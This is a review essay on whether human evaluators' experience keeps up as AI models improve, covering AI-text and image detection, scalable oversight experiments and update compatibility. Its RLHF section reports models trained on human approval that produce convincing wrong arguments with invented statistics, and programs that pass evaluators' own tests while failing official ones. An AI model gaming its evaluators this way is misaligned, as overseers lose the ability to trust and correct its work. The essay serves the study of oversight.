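Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1% of all explanations, but readers relied on it less when articles were disguised. They mentioned it in 57.1% of their correct explanations for o1-pro's articles and in 42.3% for the disguised ones. Some clues disappeared altogether. About two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles featured somebody called Emily or Sarah, which only Reader 1 had noticed, but o1-pro tended to name real people.

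Reader 3 mistakenly took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" in o1-pro's articles as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used plenty of them. Reader 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, but in 66.7% of those for o1-pro and 83.3% of those for the disguised articles. Reader 3 therefore seems to have started relying on this rule when the new model arrived, rather than carrying it over from earlier models, and without feedback had no way to find out that it was wrong.

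Readers 4 and 5 did best on o1-pro's two batches. Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, how specific its details were and why anyone would have written it. Reader 5 asked whether the quotations sounded like things people say. Such clues plausibly stay useful longer than a list of words, because a model can drop the word "crucial" more easily than it can give an article a purpose. The three readers who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues in the one o1-pro article that the majority vote missed, which fits this explanation, although the pattern comes from only five people.

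These results also help show whether evaluators fail because they lack experience or because the output has become harder for anyone to judge. Readers 1, 2, 4 and 5 had no more experience of o1-pro than Reader 3 did, but they could still tell its articles from human ones. The articles contained signs that they were AI-written, but Reader 3 was looking at the wrong features. Practice on a few dozen articles labelled as human or AI might have corrected this, but Russell and colleagues didn't test it.

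### Was it experience that made the difference?

The gap between 92.7% and 56.7% is not a fair estimate of the effect of experience, because people had to score highly on the first batch of articles to count as "experts". Russell and colleagues first tested five people, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten others with backgrounds similar to that person's and tested them on five hard articles from the first batch. Those who got at least four right went on to the rest of the batch, and the researchers kept anyone who got at least 54 of the 60 right. Only four of the ten qualified, even though all had relevant experience.

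The later batches are a better test because nobody had to pass them to stay in the study. They show that the skill was real and that it carried over to a different model for four of the five readers. However, a sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

People who edit AI text for a living may also have been unusually attentive readers before they used a chatbot. Random assignment controls for this, and *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used it on a small scale. The experimenters showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, asked them to pick the human-written one, and randomly chose who would learn the answer after each pair. Those who got this feedback became more accurate and better calibrated in their confidence. Many had begun with false beliefs, for instance that AI text would be stylistically rigid. So experience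 with feedback does teach people to recognise AI writing, at least within one session and one set of texts.

Knowing the subject seems to help much less. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, a Youden index of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In another, eight experienced peer reviewers struggled to identify AI-written abstracts in their own field, shoulder and elbow surgery.

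Newer studies of general readers show no better results. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 43.0% of the posts that a model, in some cases Claude Sonnet 4.6, had reworked. They could also answer "don't know", and they called only about 22% of the untouched posts AI, so they had some ability to tell the two apart despite a recognition rate below 50% (the index is again about 0.21). The task was also harder than Russell's, because a person had originally written every post.

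*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that news readers couldn't distinguish AI text from human text at all, whether the AI text came from GPT-4o or from much smaller models. Readers who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate (correlation 0.35), but that familiarity has little to do with having used the models.

None of this contradicts Russell and colleagues, because their claim was about a small and unusual group. A proper repeat would test people who have edited AI text for years on articles by, say, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written. Some of these reviewers may have similar experience, since readers of books about AI are quite likely to use it daily. But nobody knows who wrote the accused books, so the paper leaves open whether the reviewers recognise AI writing or only suspect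 it.

### Images

People can learn to spot AI pictures too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a 30-minute course that 32 US intelligence analysts took in 2024. An expert showed them 50 AI images and 7 real photographs and pointed out typical faults, such as malformed hands, garbled lettering, and shadows that don't match the light. Each analyst judged 40 images before the course and 40 afterwards. Half saw set A first and the other half saw set B first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

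After a training course, analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, which analysts became less likely to call fake. Everyone took the course halfway through the test, after the first 40 images, so practice on those images could explain some of the improvement.

Other courses have had the opposite effect on real pictures. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 184 people were randomly assigned to training or no training. The trained group's accuracy rose by 3.69 points, but it got worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than ordinary viewers at spotting synthetic ones. According to Kamali and colleagues,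 the training in that study also made people more suspicious of real faces. An evaluator who has learned to expect fakes may catch more of them simply by labelling more pictures as fake.

The course for analysts used images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and the test images came from the same generation of image models. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the analysts would detect images from a later generator that draws hands correctly. Images from later generators are not always harder to detect. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier training experiment in which faces from StyleGAN3 had more obvious faults than those from its predecessor, StyleGAN2.

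Researchers have run the test that is missing here, but on software detectors rather than people. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana correctly classified 97.57% of that generator's figures, but only 28.40% of figures from a GPT image model. *REALIS* (2026) found a less consistent pattern with photographs. Playground v2.5 was among the easiest generators to detect, easier than several in the detectors' training data, even though it was absent from that data. Previous exposure to a generator is evidently only one of the factors that affect how well an evaluator recognises its output.

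### What happened to detection software when new models came out

The best measurements of how well a detector handles a successor model's output come from text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built a detector that estimates whether AI wrote a passage in a mathematical paper from a picture of the page. They removed proofs and ordinary paragraphs, one at a time, from papers that predate ChatGPT and had 15 language models fill the gaps. They then trained the detector on the resulting pairs of human and AI passages.

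GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared while Huang and colleagues were writing the paper, so they tested the detector on both. They then added 269 passages from GPT-6 Astra and 881 from Opus 5.5 to its training data and tested it again. The table gives true positive rates in per cent, with the detector set to flag only about one human passage in 20,000. "Familiar models" is the average for the five leading models in the original training data. The last two columns give the drop and the gain from retraining in a crossed experiment.

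| New model's passages | Familiar models | New model, before retraining | New model, after retraining | Drop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 78.2 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 58.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prose | 85.6 | 22.1 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| Opus 5.5, proofs | 78.2 | 42.7 | 59.4 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| Opus 5.5, prose | 85.6 | 27.1 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 33.3 |

Retraining recovered nearly all of the drop in the detection rate for GPT-6 Astra's proofs, so the detector had failed there because it lacked experience of the model. In the other three rows, retraining recovered about half to two thirds of the drop. The rest doesn't necessarily mean the passages were harder to recognise, because the new examples made up only about 1.5% of the training data and more might have helped. Retraining made almost no difference to a related detector that reads the typesetting code behind the page,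 which found 41.5% of Opus 5.5's prose before retraining and 42.0% afterwards. Each of these rates for the new models is based on roughly 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little.

An earlier test gave little sign of this. Huang and colleagues left out four models in turn, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and checked how well a smaller version of SnapJudge recognised the one it hadn't seen. It lost only 6.8 points on proofs and 4.1 on prose. That test was more forgiving because it allowed more false alarms, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The models left out were also closely related to the ones kept in. Doing well on an unfamiliar model from the same period, as Russell's readers did with Claude, is therefore weaker evidence about the next generation than it looks.

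Some of the accuracy a detector loses is due only to a poorly set threshold. The commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 32.4% of leading models' proofs when Huang and colleagues used its own labels, and 65.6% when they reset its threshold for this kind of text. Its scores separated the passages fairly well, but its own labels flagged too few as AI-written. A human evaluator facing a new model could have the same problem, and would then mainly need to adjust how readily she flags text, rather than learn new clues.

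In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026), who works at the testing organisation ETS, explains that detectors built on broad statistical features of a text tend to work better on text from unfamiliar models. Detectors that learn directly from raw text usually score slightly higher on familiar models but can fail badly on new ones. Among Russell's readers, Reader 2's word list and Reader 4's interest in why an article existed differ in much the same way.

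Mathematical writing is an unusually hard case, but recent models are still recognisable in ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document, without giving them any examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts in a collection of public benchmarks, as did Pangram 4.1, with almost no false alarms. On 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on older fiction. If software can do this, the signs must still be there, and people who miss them could in principle learn to see them.

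### Recognising a source is not judging its work

An evaluator could match Reader 4's record at recognising AI text and still be unable to find a mistake in a proof. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the proofs in their collection were correct. Their detectors flagged correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and flagged none of the human proofs that contained errors, because they were responding to style. Russell's readers also seldom relied on factual accuracy, and didn't need it to recognise AI text.

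Conversely, people who can't recognise AI writing may still be good judges of its quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a poetry experiment in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, yet rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty. Clark and colleagues had already advised researchers in 2021 to ask whether a text is useful to its reader instead of whether it seems human.

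## Can experienced people still tell good answers from bad as models improve?

An experimenter can test whether people still judge well when a model changes by asking the same people to judge two models' answers to the same questions. If their accuracy changes, the difference between the models' answers is probably the cause. Such studies are slow and expensive because the questions need known correct answers that the evaluators can't look up.

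### A model trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training also rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

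Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge small models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reference answers came from readers with no time limit for the reading task, and from an average of 34 official tests per problem for the programming task.

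The false positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators call correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions the model failed would not be mistaken for a change in the evaluators. All figures are percentages.

| Task and source of reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
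|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. In the first reading condition, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A growing gap in ability can't explain these results, because the models' ability barely changed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

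Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so the extra mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. Most evaluators were affected. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the condition, made more mistakes with the trained model.

Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. An argument might switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or include evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more believable.

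The programming task bears more directly on experience. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated this in training by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest official tests. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote (three to five per program), whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one case, the later program passed every test the evaluator tried and the earlier one did not, although the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

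Evaluators also tended to look for lines that would crash on unusual input, but the trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its code was also more tangled, so evaluators found it harder to follow and relied even more on their tests. Habits that had worked well before became unreliable because the training had in effect selected for programs that got past them.

Practice might have fixed this, but the study measured only the drop, not the gain from retraining. Nobody in it judged a long run of the trained model's programs and was told which verdicts were right. A student who saw a few dozen of these failures might well have learned to write harder tests. A professional software tester might also have done better, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

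### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn little besides how to make its answers sound correct.

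Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. They reran only one of the three conditions, the reading task with general preferences, and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault. Wen's group replied that limited information is realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything.

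The criticism of the training is convincing, so Wen's figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary developer would produce such a model by accident. But the 45 evaluators did get worse at judging the output. Errors that slip past familiar checks pose the same problem for evaluators however the model came to make them.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it.

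Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covered refusals, evasions and text that wasn't an answer. Larger models with more training on instructions and feedback gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. It improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

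An experienced user can misjudge which sums a model will get right. Someone who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers will naturally trust it with 3913 + 92, but Zhou and colleagues found that models of that period could still fail on sums like this. Nobody would have made that mistake with the earliest models, which failed at addition so often that people didn't use them for it.

In a separate study, people marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Participants misjudged the answers between 10% and 40% of the time, according to Futurism. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people accepted wrong answers, the dangerous mistake, against the difficulty of the question. This mistake was rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. People could tell which questions were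 hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them.

Those results are broken down by difficulty, not by model, so they don't establish that people became worse judges as models grew. But people can accept more errors even if their skill stays the same, because the mix of answers can change. Suppose a user accepts all right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An early model gives 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 non-answers, so she accepts 6 errors. A later model gives 60 right answers, 35 wrong ones and 5 non-answers, so she accepts 10 or 11. Although she accepts more errors, they make up a smaller share of the answers she accepts (about 15%, down from 23%). Whether she is better off depends on how much harm each error does.

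Most participants had no special expertise, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the study is better evidence about how members of the public judged chatbot answers in 2023 than about what a trained grader would miss today.

### Doctors who could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic health conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria for grading the replies.

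OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with and without a model's answer to work from. In the tests from September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, while physicians working unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the physicians, who could no longer improve the models' answers. Over roughly the same period, the best OpenAI score on the whole test rose from 0.32, for the August 2024 GPT-4o, to 0.60, for o3.

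Medicine changed very little in those months, so the physicians' knowledge was still current, but it no longer added much to this kind of answer. The answers could still have been better, since 0.60 is well below a perfect score of 1.

However, improving an answer is a different skill from judging one. A physician might correctly notice that an answer lacks a warning and add it, but then cut a paragraph worth just as many points, so her edit gains nothing overall. She might also be able to tell which of two answers is safer without being able to write a better one. HealthBench didn't test whether physicians could make that kind of comparison.

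GPT-4.1 marked the replies using the physicians' criteria, rather than physicians marking them themselves. It agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but its own answers were among those it marked. OpenAI acknowledges that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the format may have favoured the models.

### Sandwiching

Studying how people will supervise models that surpass them is difficult because nobody can check the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenter checks those answers against the experts'.

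In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in which people just chatted with a model before answering multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other was about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

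| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with its best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored much higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it, also by a wide margin. These averages come from only four people per task, though. Bowman and colleagues started with five per task but dropped one from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. The decision made sense because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model, but it removed the two people who most resembled expert evaluators.

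Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, and they formed firm views about the model. They trusted it on facts but distrusted its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. One noted that it could do calculus despite being poor at arithmetic. Yet their scores rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second half of the questions. What they learned was also specific to one model, so a grader who kept double-checking a later model's arithmetic might be checking for the wrong errors.

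Access to the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote had the maximum possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped, but a reanalysis of the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that participants sent fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). They did best when they hadn't talked to the model at all. The same was true in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. On the reading task, the length of the conversation made no significant difference in either version.

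Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model's. The transcripts alone don't prove this, because people presumably talk for longer about questions they find hard, whatever their strategy. But a rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the result.

Each question had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A person who guesses whenever she doesn't know must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If she defers to the model on the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, she will score

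43 + 57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

The participants scored 75.4%. For timed reading, the same calculation gives about 72%, but they scored 76.8%, so they probably did more than defer to the model. Several asked the model for quotations and checked them against the story. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions the person can't answer. If it does worse on those, deferring would score less than 76%, and the participants' own scrutiny must have made up the difference.

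The rule is a sensible way to get answers, but as a way of supervising a model, it catches errors only on questions the person could already answer. On a 100-question exam, a model that is right 57% of the time makes about 43 mistakes. If these are spread evenly across the questions, she will catch about 18 and miss about 25. If a later model makes only 5 mistakes, all on questions she can't answer, she will catch none. Her score will have risen to 95%, which looks like excellent supervision, but the model would have scored 95% without her.

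Tests of an oversight method should therefore compare it with simply accepting the model's answer, because unaided people are much too easy to outperform once the model is better than they are.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. A second group, who also read the model's arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

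The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final verdict. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

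Participants who researched without a list of suggested questions got 74% right, and those with one got 73%. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75% without doing the roughly 16 hours of research. The lists probably failed because many of the questions were irrelevant. Experts who looked at the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

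The effect on confidence is more worrying. After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to detect its errors.

Some of this rise in confidence could be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 60% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A careful researcher who finds no flaw in an answer should raise her confidence from 75% to about 88%, even though some of those answers will be wrong. If she finds a flaw, her confidence should drop to zero. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 35%. In Recchia's experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants were treating weak or irrelevant findings as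 support.

Participants' explanations fit this, as many took the absence of a clear contradiction as confirmation. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They note that language models show it too, which matters when AI judges are used instead of people.

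All 48 questions had two options and came from fields most participants didn't know, so the study provides little evidence about how well a surgeon would check the surgery questions. Recchia and colleagues stress that more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debates, might work better.

### A track record helps only if people can see it

Recchia's participants were told that the model was usually right, but people often have to work out for themselves how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation showed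 how much participants had come to rely on it.

Participants learned from seeing the correct answer after each conversation. They went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they didn't notice that the unhelpful assistant was always wrong, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A good record also made false claims persuasive. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right in the first four conversations was highly persuasive in the fifth even when it argued for a wrong answer, though only 24 people saw this sequence.

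A professional grader may notice more over months of work than someone can in five conversations. But she may learn little about the model's reliability if she rarely finds out which of her judgments were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a newer model can easily increase without being more accurate.

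### Deceived, deferring or facing harder errors?

People may accept a better model's mistakes because its wrong answers are more deceptive, because they defer to it, or because the remaining errors are harder to find. The studies support each explanation in different circumstances.

Deference alone can't explain Wen's result. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, so they had no reason to trust one version more than the other. The wrong answers themselves must have become more convincing, and training on approval was enough to cause this. It's fair to say the evaluators were deceived, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the model intended to deceive them.

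Deference is the more natural explanation in Recchia's main experiment, because people knew the model was usually right and said this had swayed them. Deception may also have played some part, since GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, which may have made its wrong answers unusually persuasive.

Harder errors are more difficult to define, because an error that is hard for one person with three minutes can be easy for another with an hour. These experiments needed reference answers, so they included only errors that someone could find. Untimed readers could identify the wrong answers in Wen's experiment, and specialists could in Recchia's. Because the evidence leaves out errors that no one can detect, it may understate how much harder the strongest models' mistakes are. It also leaves open how large a gap in ability an evaluator can bridge.

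*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at Google DeepMind, comes closest to separating two reasons people miss an AI's mistakes: they defer to the AI, or the mistakes are hard to spot. People working without AI help checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The majority vote of several people was right on 80.6% of the sentences, and an AI fact-checker was right on 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote's fell to 71.3%. People who hadn't seen the AI's judgments could therefore still correct some of its mistakes.

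Jain and colleagues found that the effect of AI help on these sentences depended on what people were shown. People who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they became more accurate and were not misled when the AI was wrong. Using the AI's verdicts where it was confident, and the verdicts of people shown only this evidence elsewhere, gave 91.3% accuracy overall, better than the AI alone. So at least some deference comes from showing evaluators the model's opinion before they have formed their own.

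As the raters got better with practice and could do more for themselves, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pointed towards a verdict began to make them less accurate.

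## Does knowing an earlier system help in predicting what a later one will do?

Nobody checks everything an AI system produces. A doctor with a full clinic, or a tester with one week before a release, looks hardest where the system's past behavior leads her to expect trouble. Part of an evaluator's experience is therefore a set of predictions about outputs she hasn't read. A new version can make those predictions wrong even if she is as good as ever at judging the answers she does read.

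### Error boundaries

A system's error boundary is the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Users learn this boundary by accepting recommendations and finding out which were right. After enough cases, they form a rule of thumb about when to trust the system.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but, without her knowing, makes new errors on elderly patients.

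Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and always decides correctly when she works through a case herself. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She checks every younger patient and accepts the system's answers for the elderly ones, so she catches every error. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, so she misses every one if she keeps to her routine.

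A colleague who accepts every recommendation without checking would have gone from 50 errors to 20, so the upgrade helped him even though it hurt her. They now make the same 20 errors, although she does 800 checks.

### An upgrade halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on paid online workers. Each played 150 rounds of a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled box-like objects as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's label or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and having the answer computed earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to label the objects themselves. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, from the feedback they received after every round.

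Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%. After 75 rounds it rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- **Same boundary:** Marvin's errors stayed confined to the same kind of object.
- **Compatible:** the errors shrank to part of the old set, such as small blue squares, with no new ones.
- **Incompatible:** Marvin began to get some objects wrong that it had previously got right.

We can use the payoffs to calculate what old knowledge is worth after each of the last two. This table shows earnings per 100 objects. Its last column assumes the worst case, in which none of the new version's errors overlap with the old ones.

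| Player's strategy | Before the update | After a compatible update | After a wholly incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Follow the old boundary | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Follow the new boundary | n/a | $3.40 | $3.40 |

In the worst case, a player who keeps using the old boundary accepts 80 labels, 65 of them right and 15 wrong. She earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, a fifth of what she would earn by ignoring everything she knew and accepting every label.

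The real players behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. After an incompatible update, they did worse than players whose Marvin hadn't improved, while a compatible update raised their earnings. Both updates moved from a boundary with two features to one with three, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference. Performance dipped while players relearned where Marvin went wrong, then settled again.

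These conditions were favorable for relearning because players saw every mistake immediately and the boundary could be described in three words. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn a boundary more easily when it involves fewer features and the errors aren't partly random. No one could describe a large language model's errors in three words, and many users never find out which answers were wrong.

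### How compatible are real updates?

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. In the invented hospital, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is wrong about 20 of those, so the overall score is 930 ÷ 950 = 98%. But the score is only 180 ÷ 200 = 90% among elderly patients, the only ones the doctor has stopped checking. To protect her, a developer would need to know where she trusts the system, which is hard to find out when thousands of users have each learned something different about it.

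The same score could be calculated for two language models that have answered the same questions. Bansal and colleagues calculated it for much simpler software, comparing predictors trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. For logistic regression, a standard statistical method, compatibility was 72% when predicting whether convicts would reoffend, 66% for loan defaults, and 40% for deaths in hospital. In the hospital case, the version trained on 5,000 examples got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier version had got right.

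The 40% figure is extreme. The new mortality predictor was better than the old one at ranking patients by risk (0.77 against 0.68), but a better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct yes-or-no verdicts. A new version that fails on 60% of its predecessor's successes can match the old accuracy only if the old version was right at most 62.5% of the time. A small neural network trained on the same problem kept 76% of its predecessor's successes. Still, none of the six updates came close to 100%, and developers have no reason to expect that from ordinary training, which ignores what the previous version got right.

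*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) also suggests a remedy, an extra penalty during training for errors on examples the old version handled correctly. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible while barely reducing accuracy. Beyond that point, developers had to give up some accuracy to gain more compatibility.

### Do users notice that the model has changed?

An evaluator who knows that a system has changed can at least be more careful. But upgrades are often unannounced, and then she has to detect the change from the system's outputs.

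In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to make eight searches each for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each search randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 version of Microsoft's face recognition model. From the second search on, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search, and they were right 48.9% of the time.

People said the model had changed 57.0% of the time when it had and 61.6% of the time when it hadn't, which gives a Youden index of about −0.05. Together, these figures show only that people leaned towards answering "different", although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing that nothing had changed.

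The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one 20, and the screen showed both counts when participants compared the searches. Neither the number of results nor the delay before they appeared, which the experimenters varied, significantly affected the answers. Participants judged by how accurate each search had seemed, which depended heavily on whether they thought they had found a match. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the new model an average of 33.6 for accuracy and the old one 18.3. So they had some sense of quality, but they couldn't use it to tell when the model had changed.

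Their own performance improved a little, as they found 62.6% of the true matches shown on the screen when using the new model and 56.1% when using the old. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model, and they accepted false matches about equally often when the results contained no true match.

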